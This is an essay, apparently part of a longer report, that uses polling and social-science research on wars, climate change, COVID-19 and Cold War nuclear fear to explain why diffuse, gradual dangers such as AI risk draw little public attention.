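A newer war can still draw more concern than a closer one. In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), which began two weeks after the first strikes on Iran, 25% of EU citizens named the conflict in the Middle East as a main concern for the EU, 20% named the invasion of Ukraine, then in its fifth year, and 15% named energy supply. Distance also matters less when a question is about Europe as a whole. In Ireland, at the other end of the continent, 35% named the war in Ukraine as one of the most important issues facing the EU in late 2025, according to the European Commission.

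### What makes a war news

Most people learn of a distant war only if editors choose to report it. The classic account of that choice is *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), in which Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge examined how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, which later researchers called news values. Several bear directly on wars:

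- Frequency: the event unfolds at the pace at which the newspaper appears. A battle fits into a day's news. The building of a dam does not, although its opening does.
- Threshold: the event is large, or suddenly gets larger.
- Meaningfulness: the event happens in a culture close to the reader's, or affects the reader's own life.
- Unexpectedness: the event is rare or surprising.
- Continuity: once something has been in the news, it tends to stay there for a while.
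- Elite nations: the event involves a powerful country.

Galtung and Ruge also predicted that editors are more likely to report an event the more of these factors it has, and that an event lacking one factor can make up for it with others. A war between poor and distant countries would thus have to be very large or very surprising to reach a Norwegian front page. The invasion of Ukraine had nearly all of these factors, including a nuclear power as the attacker, which made many Americans worry about nuclear war.

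Galtung and Ruge studied only crises that newspapers had covered, so they could not see what editors had left out. Karl Erik Rosengren raised this objection in 1970 and argued that researchers should compare the news with an independent record of events. In *What Is News?* (2001), Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested Galtung and Ruge's list on three British newspapers and found many stories that it did not explain, including celebrity gossip, entertainment and good news. They proposed ten values of their own, including magnitude, surprise, relevance to the audience and follow-ups to running stories. They too studied only published stories, but they kept relevance and surprise from the earlier list.

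### Deaths, distance and the war in Tigray

Natural disasters provide the kind of independent record that Rosengren wanted, because there are thousands of them and researchers can compare similar ones in different places. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used about 5,000 disasters from 1968 to 2002 in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), and checked which ones American television networks reported. In simplified form, their model of coverage was:

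chance of coverage = *a* × log(deaths) + effect of region + effect of type of disaster

Researchers can use such a model to calculate how many times as many deaths a disaster in one region needs to have the same chance of coverage as a disaster elsewhere. Suppose that a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by 10 percentage points, and that being in a remote region lowers it by 16. The remote disaster then needs 10^(16/10), or about 40, times as many deaths to have the same chance.

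Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster in Africa had to kill roughly 40 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of news coverage. A food shortage had to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption. An eruption is sudden and makes spectacular pictures, while a famine kills over months. This is strong evidence that harm spread over time gets less news coverage than sudden harm, although ratios this large depend on the model's assumption that each tenfold rise in deaths adds the same amount to the chance of coverage.

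William Adams had found a similar pattern in *Whose Lives Count?* (1986), a study of how American television covered 35 disasters. The death toll explained less than a tenth of the variation in coverage. The number of American tourists who visited the country was a better predictor, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as distance.

Wars are too few and too varied for such precise comparisons, but the largest ones show the same mismatch. In *Stealth Conflicts* (2008), Virgil Hawkins contrasts the heavy coverage of Israel and the Palestinians with the sparse coverage of the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed far more people.

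The war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that fighting, hunger and lack of medical care killed between 300,000 and 600,000 civilians. Others dispute those figures, and few outsiders could enter the region to check them. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in fighting, recorded more than 100,000 in Ethiopia in 2022 and just over 80,000 in Ukraine. By that count Ethiopia's war was deadlier that year, but it received far less coverage than Ukraine's in America and Europe. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, who is from Tigray, asked publicly in April 2022 whether the world gave equal attention to Black and white lives.

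Prejudice may be one reason the war in Tigray got less attention than the war in Ukraine. Access also differed. Ethiopia's government cut Tigray's telephone and internet connections and kept most journalists out, while Ukraine admitted thousands of reporters and its citizens filmed the war on their phones. The war in Ukraine also raised petrol prices in the United States, while the fighting in Tigray did not. All of these factors would have drawn more attention to Ukraine, so we cannot tell from comparing the two wars how much each factor mattered.

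### How attention to a war fades

American mentions of Ukraine fell from 9% to 1% between March and July 2022, although the war continued and, as Gallup noted, was still a dominant news story. A decline fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, but boredom among editors cannot have caused most of this one. Either people got used to the war or they stopped expecting it to reach them.

Iraq held attention for much longer, with an average of 33% of respondents naming it the most important problem through 2007. Between October and November, mentions of Iraq fell from 33% to 24%, while mentions of economic problems rose from 22% to 31%. Gallup's *Economy Eclipses Iraq as "Most Important Problem"* (2007) suggests that either the fall in insurgent attacks and American casualties had reduced concern about the war, or worry about the economy was displacing it. The poll alone could not show which explanation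 was right.

A second jump in economic worry three months later partly tested the two explanations. Between January and February 2008, the share of people naming an economic problem rose from 38% to 49%. If economic worry had been displacing concern about Iraq, mentions of the war should have fallen again, but they only went from 25% to 24%, according to Gallup's *Economy Surpasses Iraq as Most Important Problem* (2008). This favours the first explanation, though not decisively, because the people most easily distracted from the war may already have stopped naming it in November. Whit Ayres, a Republican pollster, combined the two explanations in January 2008, telling the Daily Herald that concern about Iraq was diminishing as the violence fell and that the economy was "filling the vacuum".

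Attention to the war in the Middle East has been less steady. Gallup recorded 8% in April 2026, 3% in July, 7% in September and 4% in October. The changes between April and September are too large to be sampling noise, so attention to a war can recover while the war continues.

Concern about terrorism fell furthest, to under 0.5% by August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). The United States has had no attack on the scale of September 11 in the 25 years since. Even the strongest personal connection to a danger seems to fade without new events to renew it.

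These wars suggest that the spread of AI's dangers across the world and over years does not fully explain why AI gets little attention. In July 2022 the war in Ukraine had a front line, a starting date and daily coverage, but 1% of Americans named it, the same share that named computers and technology in September 2026. The wars that Americans named most often had killed Americans, and they stayed prominent only while the killing or the fear of more continued.

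## Climate change

Climate change is the best-studied danger that is both global and gradual. It has no single location or starting date, and carbon dioxide released in one country warms the whole planet for centuries. If being spread across the world and over many years is enough to keep a danger out of people's minds, we would expect climate change to get little public attention.

### Answers with and without a prompt

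The share of Americans who, when asked an open question, named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's most important problem never rose above 1% in 2026 and was under 0.5% in March, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 44% of people in the same March survey worried about climate change a great deal, close to the record of 46% in 2020. This means that fewer than one in 80 of those who worried a great deal named it as the most important problem.

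Other pollsters' questions fall between these extremes. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, people picked three issues from a list. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports how worried 1,068 surveyed adults said they were.

| Question put to Americans in 2026 | Share |
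|---|---|
| Gallup: most important problem, no list (March) | under 0.5% |
| Research!America: one of the three most serious issues, from a list | 14.5% |
| Gallup: worry "a great deal" (March) | 44% |
| Yale and George Mason: at least "somewhat worried" (April) | 66% |

Giving respondents a list of problems probably explains most of the increase from under 0.5% to 14.5%, and not making them choose between problems explains the further increase to 44%.

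The priority people give an issue can also fall over time while their stated worry stays high. In Research!America's figures, climate change fell from 26.4% in 2024 to 14.5% in 2026, while worry in Gallup's polls stayed near its record. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2024 and 2026 lists may have differed, since "political conflict" went from 27.2% to zero.

Since 2017, an average of 69% of Democrats have worried a great deal about climate change, compared with 11% of Republicans, whose figure fell to a new low of 6% in 2026. But Republicans' lack of worry can't explain why so few people named the environment in answer to the open question. Even if everyone who named it was a Democrat, they would make up no more than a few percent of Democrats.

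### What psychological distance predicts

The most popular explanation is that climate change feels far away. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the theory behind it in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010). By their account, people measure distance from themselves, here and now, along four dimensions:

- Time: a flood in 2080 is farther away than a flood this weekend.
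- Space: for a Canadian, a drought in Somalia is farther away than one in Alberta.
- Social closeness: harm to strangers, or to people not yet born, is farther away than harm to one's own children.
- Likelihood: something that might happen is farther away than something that certainly will.

The dimensions affect one another, so an event in a remote place also tends to feel less likely.

Trope and Liberman argue that a person's construal, or mental picture, of something depends on how distant it is. People picture distant things abstractly, in terms of their purpose and general features, and near things concretely, in terms of details and practical steps. In their early experiments, people who imagined reading a science-fiction book a year later tended to describe it as broadening their horizons, while those who imagined reading it the next day tended to describe turning pages.

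Researchers and campaigners reasoned that people put off dealing with an abstract danger because it frightens them less and suggests nothing to do today. They concluded that making climate change feel nearer should lead people to worry more and act more.

The theory predicts that people judge a distant goal mostly by whether it is desirable, and a near one by whether it is feasible and what it costs. A town might support protecting its coast by 2060 but vote down a sea wall when the bill is due next year. Bringing a danger nearer can therefore increase support for action by making the threat more vivid, but also reduce support by making the cost more vivid.

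### Whether people feel that it is distant

Most Americans (61%) think the effects of climate change have already begun, Gallup found in March 2026, while 12% expect them only after their own lifetime and 14% think they will never happen. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 47% said global warming is harming Americans "right now" and 46% said they had felt its effects themselves. Peter Howe, a geographer interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, says people broadly report that their local weather is getting warmer.

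Respondents to the same Yale and George Mason survey were more likely to expect climate change to harm distant people than themselves or those near them. At least moderate harm was expected by 68% for future generations and 64% for the world's poor, compared with 58% for people in the United States, 51% for their own community and 45% for themselves.

*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) reports a national survey of 1,822 people in Britain, who similarly saw climate change as near on some of the four dimensions and far on others. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews opinion polls from around the world and finds that most people see climate change as happening now and close to home.

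Survey results are some evidence against the idea that distance explains low attention to climate change. When Gallup first asked in 1997, 25% of Americans expected climate change to threaten them or their way of life during their lifetime. The figure is now 45%, but still only about 1% name the subject unprompted. A defender of the theory could reply that people can expect a threat within their lifetime without feeling that it is close. A 30-year-old, for example, may be picturing herself at 80.

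### Experiments that make it seem nearer

A survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people who feel that climate change is close tend to be more concerned about it. The causation could run either way, since worried people may be quicker to notice odd weather nearby. The same survey found that people who expected serious effects in developing countries were more prepared to act, so distant harm can also motivate people.

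Experiments avoid the problem of causal direction by randomly assigning people to read about nearby effects, but their results are mixed. In *Personally Relevant Climate Change* (2013), Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford showed 324 residents of British Columbia a message about local effects, a message about global effects or no message. They found that the local message increased people's engagement with the issue. But when Spence and Pidgeon compared local and distant effects in *Framing and communicating climate change* (2010), participants judged climate change to be more severe after reading about the distant ones.

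In *Personalized risk messaging can reduce climate concerns* (2019), Matto Mildenberger, Mark Lubell and Michelle Hummel gave residents of the San Francisco Bay Area information about the risk from rising seas where they lived. This sometimes reduced concern about sea-level rise among people who believed that climate change was happening. Many of them presumably learned that their own home was safer than they had imagined. The information had no effect on how much people were willing to pay to protect the region.

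That result points to a difficulty with many of these experiments. A message about local effects usually changes the danger as well as its distance. Someone in Cardiff who reads about wetter Welsh winters is thinking about a nearer but much milder danger than someone who reads about famine. Adrian Brügger and colleagues reviewed this research in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (2015) and concluded that stressing nearby effects can work, do nothing or backfire. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute likewise found no consistent increase in action.

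The experiments mostly measure what people think or intend just after reading a text. They do not test whether people who read about local effects would name climate change to a pollster a month later, so they are better evidence about concern than about attention.

### Heat, floods and fires

A flooded street brings climate change closer than any leaflet can, and weather strikes places more or less at random. Sisco, Bosetti and Weber (2016), in *Do Extreme Weather Events Generate Attention to Climate Change?*, used this to study 10,748 weather events across the United States between December 2011 and November 2014. For each event they compared the number of local Twitter messages about climate change before and after it began. In simplified form:

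relative increase = (messages after − messages before) ÷ messages before

If a county's residents posted 20 such messages a day before a heatwave and 26 a day after it started, the increase would be 30%. The method compares each place with itself, so the result is not affected if people in some places always tweet more about the climate than people elsewhere.

Attention was reliably higher just after events began. Coastal floods, droughts, wildfires, excessive heat, strong wind and hail all had detectable effects. So did extreme cold and heavy snow, and some of those tweets may have been making fun of climate change. The effect of temperature depended on how unusual it was for the place, so a 35°C day should draw more comment in Seattle than in Phoenix, while the effect of wind depended on its absolute speed.

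Warm or extreme weather has small and brief effects on opinion about climate change. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) found that Americans became one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming for every three degrees Fahrenheit that the past week's temperature was above normal. *Extreme weather events and climate change concern* (David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor, 2016) compared storm records with several years of opinion surveys and found that recent extreme weather raised concern modestly, but weather from further back had no effect.

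Longer warm spells may raise concern about climate change more than shorter ones do. Gallup reports that in 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans said the winter had been unusually warm, the share who worried a great deal about climate change was at least five percentage points higher than the year before. But these are only three winters, and the 2012 increase followed the lowest reading of the period, so some recovery was likely anyway.

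Weather also has to remind people of climate change before it can affect their views on it. Among Americans who found the winter of 2026 warmer than usual, 68% blamed human-caused climate change for the difference, compared with 45% of those who found it colder. After the British floods of 2013–14, flood victims who blamed climate change saw it as a greater risk and were more willing to act, according to research cited in Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*. Those victims may already have been more worried before the floods. Inside Climate News' *Many People Aren't Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather* adds that other stories soon replace even widely covered disasters in the news.

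Politics also limits the effect. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) found that Californians living within five kilometres of a wildfire became five or six percentage points more likely to vote for environmental measures, but almost entirely in Democratic areas.

Gradual change also attracts less attention because people get used to it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues examined more than two billion American tweets. They found that people commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them for a few years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather from about two to eight years earlier. A summer that would have astonished people in 1990 can therefore pass without remark if the last five were similar. COVID-19 arrived too quickly for people to adjust their idea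 of normal.

Attention can also rise without physical harm. The global climate strikes, in which school pupils walked out of class, had specific dates and places, unlike warming itself. Sisco, Silvia Pianta, Elke Weber and Valentina Bosetti found that the strikes sharply raised searches about climate change in 46 countries.

### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry hypothesis is a rival to the explanation based on the danger's distance. Weber, a psychologist, proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. The Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* dates the phrase to 2006, although Weber had published the underlying idea in 1997. In an early example, farmers in Argentina worried less about the climate when political troubles grew, even though the climate risk had not changed.

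The 2008 financial crisis fits the hypothesis only partly. Weber and the British psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh described the recession as pushing out concern about climate change, and the share of Americans who worried a great deal about it dropped to 25% in 2011. But mentions of economic problems in Gallup's open question peaked at 86% in February 2009 and had fallen to 72% by March 2011. If economic worry had been crowding out climate worry, climate worry should have been lowest in 2009. The growing split between Republicans and Democrats over climate change could also have lowered the 2011 share.

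A recession develops over many months, so it is hard to separate from everything else that happens meanwhile. COVID-19 arrived quickly and had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of the climate. Researchers therefore treated it as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one thing suddenly enough for them to measure the consequences. The hypothesis becomes a prediction about the sign of *b* in a simple equation:

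change in worry about climate = *a* + *b* × change in worry about COVID-19

If the pool of worry is finite, *b* should be negative, and if the two worries are independent, it should be about zero. If alarm about one thing makes people more anxious about others, which psychologists call affect generalisation, *b* should be positive. To test the finite pool of attention hypothesis, "worry" can be replaced with "attention". Under this hypothesis, threats compete for attention even if worry about each stays the same.

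### Attention to the climate during the pandemic

Attention to climate change fell sharply in March 2020. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) used data on every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020, and counted those whose title or short description contained "climate change" or "global warming". These links made up 0.25% of all shares on a typical day until March 23, 2020, and 0.05% from March 24 to August 8, a fall of 80%.

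Spisak and colleagues found that the number of climate links had fallen as well as their share. The share fell by a similar proportion across the country, from 0.37% to 0.07% in the West and from 0.21% to 0.04% in the South. Sharing rebounded in the autumn, during record wildfires, then returned to its earlier low level. The rebound was largest in the West, where the worst fires were, so being near a disaster still increased climate sharing during the pandemic.

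Attention to climate change may have been unusually high before the pandemic, because the preceding months included huge climate strikes and Australia's bushfires. British data suggest that this explains only part of the fall. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, examined about 124 million tweets posted in the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% from March to August 2020. The highest monthly share in the later period (0.085%) was below the lowest in the earlier one (0.104%).

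Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found the same thing from day to day. People posted fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. The study covered nearly 19 million tweets (Stony Brook Medicine, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, 2022). Climate discussion declined even though Twitter had more daily users in 2020 and 2021, American wildfires burned a larger area and the Atlantic had more hurricanes. Traditional news outlets also covered climate change more in 2021.

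### Worry about the climate during the pandemic

Worry about climate change followed a different pattern. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in the second half of June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Surveying the same people twice matters because a change in the average between two different samples may only reflect who answered.

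Participants rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of the size of a change, was 0.09, below the usual threshold for a small effect. It is the change in the average divided by the spread of people's answers (their standard deviation). On four of five other questions, participants had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

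The survey also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. People were almost evenly divided about the United Kingdom's future, with 43% choosing COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. Many people still considered climate change the greater threat after three months confined by the virus, even though climate change is the slower danger.

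Evensen and colleagues raise two possible weaknesses in these results as a test of worry. The questions were about how serious and how real climate change is, which a person can answer without feeling worried. The first survey also took place nearly a year before the pandemic, so concern could have risen during the strikes of 2019 and then fallen back. But people who had heard about the strikes, the Australian fires or floods at home changed their view of how serious climate change was no more than people who had not heard about them. That makes a large rise followed by an equally large fall less likely.

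*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. A large American survey that followed people over time confirmed the pattern.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier summary of the project, uses about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too, so *b* was positive. As with climate change, people paid less attention to terrorism but worried about it more. Attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention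 to the virus, presumably because the virus was causing the economic trouble. Threats therefore compete for attention mainly when people see no connection between them.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues tested whether the relationship arose because people saw the pandemic and climate change as similar, for instance as two global emergencies that scientists had warned about. They found that perceived similarity explained only part of the relationship. The result for terrorism also counts against this explanation, since few people would see much resemblance between terrorism and a pandemic.

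Ogunbode and colleagues describe a study of young Britons in which those who often worried about the climate also worried more about politics, the economy and their relationships. That could mean that some people are anxious about everything. Following individuals over time removes this explanation, because a stable trait can't explain why one person's worries rise together from one month to the next, although an event such as losing a job might.

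### The dispute over what tweets reveal

Some researchers dispute that worry about climate change held steady. Smirnov and Hsieh found that when COVID-19 surged, the remaining tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeats the analysis on nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three standard tools for detecting emotion in text and accounting for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety again declined during surges, though the effect weakened each year from 2020 to 2022.

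The tweets appear to support the idea of a finite pool of worry, but the surveys are better evidence because they went back to the same people. Different people were tweeting about climate change in April 2020 than in September 2019. If frightened members of the public moved on to the virus while scientists and charities kept posting in their usual sober tone, the average tweet would become calmer without anybody worrying less.

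Surveys have the opposite weakness, because asking people about climate change makes them think about it. They may then report a settled opinion rather than what they felt that week. Spisak and colleagues point out that some people may also exaggerate their concern because it seems respectable. Both sets of results could therefore be right, since people may still have considered climate change alarming but felt alarmed less often because they rarely thought about it.

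Such steady worry may also be particular to climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that since the recession, climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, so new threats no longer push it out. If so, worry about a newer, less familiar danger could be easier to displace.

### Worry that outlasts attention

Public attention to a diffuse risk can collapse while worry about it barely changes. In 2021, a year into the pandemic, Gallup still found at least 40% of Americans worrying a great deal about climate change, although a politician judging public opinion by Facebook in April 2020 would have concluded that Americans had largely stopped caring about it. New cases or casualties keep reminding people of an acute crisis. People get few such reminders of a diffuse risk, so they can worry about it for years while rarely searching for it, discussing it or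 naming it in response to an open survey question.

Competition for attention also implies that interest should recover when the rival threat recedes, and at first it did. The share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month reached a record 57% in 2021–22, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. By April 2026 it had fallen to 39%, although hardly anyone was still thinking about COVID-19. The share who heard people they knew talk about global warming at least once a month fell from 25% to 17%, and 69% said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. Over the same years, the share who worried a great deal about it never dropped below 39%.

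Inflation, wars and domestic politics may have replaced the pandemic as competitors with climate change for public attention. But some other problem can always be blamed for a lack of attention to climate change, so the idea of a finite pool of attention is hard to test except when a competing problem appears as suddenly as COVID-19 did.

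## Nuclear war and the ozone hole in the 1980s

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had never fought a nuclear war, and nobody could see or feel the ozone layer, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Both dangers were global, and few of the Americans who worried about them had been harmed by either. Yet fear of nuclear war brought as many as a million people to a demonstration in New York, and concern about the ozone layer led shoppers to change their deodorant and governments to sign a treaty. These are probably the best counterexamples to the idea that a diffuse risk cannot get public attention without a disaster, but both are weaker than they first appear.

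### The nuclear freeze

By 1980 the two superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads between them. Arguments about these weapons concerned missile ranges and verification methods, which most people could not follow. That year Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that both countries simply stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Foreign Policy Association (2012) calls even this proposal "somewhat wonky" and gives much of the credit for the freeze movement to a small group of organisers. Several churches and celebrities soon backed the freeze.

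According to WNYC (2015), as many as a million people gathered in Central Park on June 12, 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. It was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the crowd in the hundreds of thousands.

Support for the freeze reached far beyond the marchers. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and reported that 77% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, with few differences by age, sex, income or education. But about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour such a treaty, and most supporters never signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

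Polls from the early 1980s differ widely on how many Americans expected a nuclear war. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters expected one within a few years. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged the available polls for each year and found that belief in a likely or inevitable nuclear war peaked at about 40% in 1982, although the questions differed in wording and time span. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52% told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even.

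People could expect a war without dwelling on it. In a March 1982 Newsweek poll, which Powell also cites, 19% said they often thought and worried about nuclear war, while 49% were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds.

### Nuclear war as the country's main problem

When Gallup asked an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, respondents rarely named nuclear war, even at the height of the protests. The figures below are from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*.

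| When Gallup asked | Fear of war, nuclear war or international tensions | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 61% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 41% |
| February 1984 | 11% | 29% |
| January 1985 | 27% | 20% |
| April 1987 | 23% | 13% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 9% |
| May 1989 | 2% | 6% |

Four months after the Central Park rally, only 3% of respondents to Gallup's question named war or international tensions, so anyone relying on that question alone would have missed one of the largest protest movements in the country's history.

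Mentions of war rose as mentions of unemployment fell, as we would expect if worries compete for attention. *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported the same shift in a separate poll from January 1985. But competition can't explain why mentions of war collapsed after April 1987, because unemployment was still fading as a worry and illegal drugs, the next major worry, had not yet displaced war. The share of people naming drugs was 11% in both April 1987 and September 1988, and jumped to 27% only in 1989.

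A better explanation is that the danger seemed to recede. In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles, and relations kept improving. Each side still had enough warheads to destroy the other many times over, so people were presumably responding to the chance of war rather than the size of the arsenals.

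Gallup's category is also broad. In January 1986, 30% named international tensions of some kind, but only 11% named nuclear war and the arms race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). So the share thinking specifically of nuclear war was probably well below 27% even at the peak. Still, 11% is far more than the 1% who now name computers and technology.

Public attention to nuclear weapons has not returned. They ranked "exceptionally low" among Americans' concerns, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016). In 2022 the United Nations warned of a nuclear danger unseen since the height of the Cold War. Kause and colleagues (2026) quote that warning in their review of research on what people believe and feel about nuclear weapons. They found renewed interest among researchers, but mostly in scattered, one-off studies.

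### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about doctors, farmers and airmen in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. According to Overpeck, about 100 million people watched it. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) reports that they were in nearly 39 million households.

The film gave people a concrete picture of nuclear war, which most had lacked. When researchers asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content, and more about ruined buildings than injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, spoke almost entirely of human suffering. Freeze groups hoped the picture would bring them recruits, so they organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. Conservatives feared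 the same result and denounced the film before most of them had seen it.

Because ABC announced the film's broadcast date in advance, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989, *Fallout From The Day After*) could survey households two weeks before it aired and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were thinking about nuclear war more, and more of them intended to do something about it. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer wanted to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity evidently had an effect as well as the film. The study had no comparison group that had escaped the publicity, so it can't rule out other causes, such as that month's news from Europe.

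Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, avoided most of that problem by telephoning random samples of Americans just before and just after the film on the same evening. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not change. The only unexpected result was a rise in support for Reagan, whose policies the freeze movement opposed. Fiske lists more than a dozen reports that found no effect on policy views, and concludes that the film mainly made people think about nuclear war more often for several weeks. Since 77% already favoured a freeze, there were few people left to persuade.

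The polls for Time magazine that Powell compares give a rough idea of how much the film affected worry relative to a real event. In June 1983, 51% of Americans worried "a lot" about nuclear war. By late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, the figure was 59%. In December, after the film, it was 60%. Worry may have had little room to rise by then, but the film had no visible effect on answers to Gallup's open question either, where mentions of war fell from 14% in October to 11% in February.

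Reagan may have been the film's most important viewer. He wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell thinks it helped change Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons over the following years, while Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists had already begun to study why some dangers frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored at 200 was judged twenty times as risky.

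The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while everyone else's followed it only moderately. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the business club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it much lower. The public's ratings reflected more than mistaken beliefs about the usual death toll. Asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, whereas the government's safety study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths.

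All four groups also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it might kill many at once. For the League members and the students, a formula of this kind predicted the average risk rating of a hazard almost perfectly:

perceived risk = *a* × dread + *b* × likelihood that a mishap is fatal + *c* × expected deaths in a normal year + *d* × expected deaths in a disastrous year

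Ratings on many of the nine characteristics were correlated, so Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few dimensions underlying many ratings, to reduce the nine to two. Slovic later called these dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unknown risk if they see it as new, invisible, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. *Perception of risk* (1987) describes a larger set of 81 hazards, in which nuclear war was at the far end of the dread scale but near the middle of the unknown scale, presumably because people had a fair idea of what a nuclear bomb does.

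The method is limited because researchers choose the hazards and the characteristics, and averaging the answers hides disagreement between individuals. More importantly, researchers give people a list of hazards, so a high score does not show how often people think of a hazard on their own. Fiske found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little since 1945, apart from growing pessimism about surviving one. If dread stayed high throughout, it can't explain why Gallup's figure rose from 3% to 27% and fell to 2% within seven years.

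Researchers have started to apply the same tradition to AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, which would put it in the same region as nuclear power. However, it uses this description as a premise for a study of attitudes to road safety and does not provide new ratings of AI alongside Slovic's hazards. Two other studies, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), use rating scales to examine how people trade AI's risks against its benefits. The second notes that earlier research has consistently found that people tend to see a technology as safer the more useful they find it. This should soften fear of AI in a way that it never softened fear of nuclear weapons, because people can use AI for everyday tasks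 such as rewriting a CV.

### Whether Hiroshima was the event

One could object that nuclear war is a poor counterexample because a nuclear disaster had already happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction risk from AI fail partly because people have no experience to relate them to. It treats *The Day After* as an exception because nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

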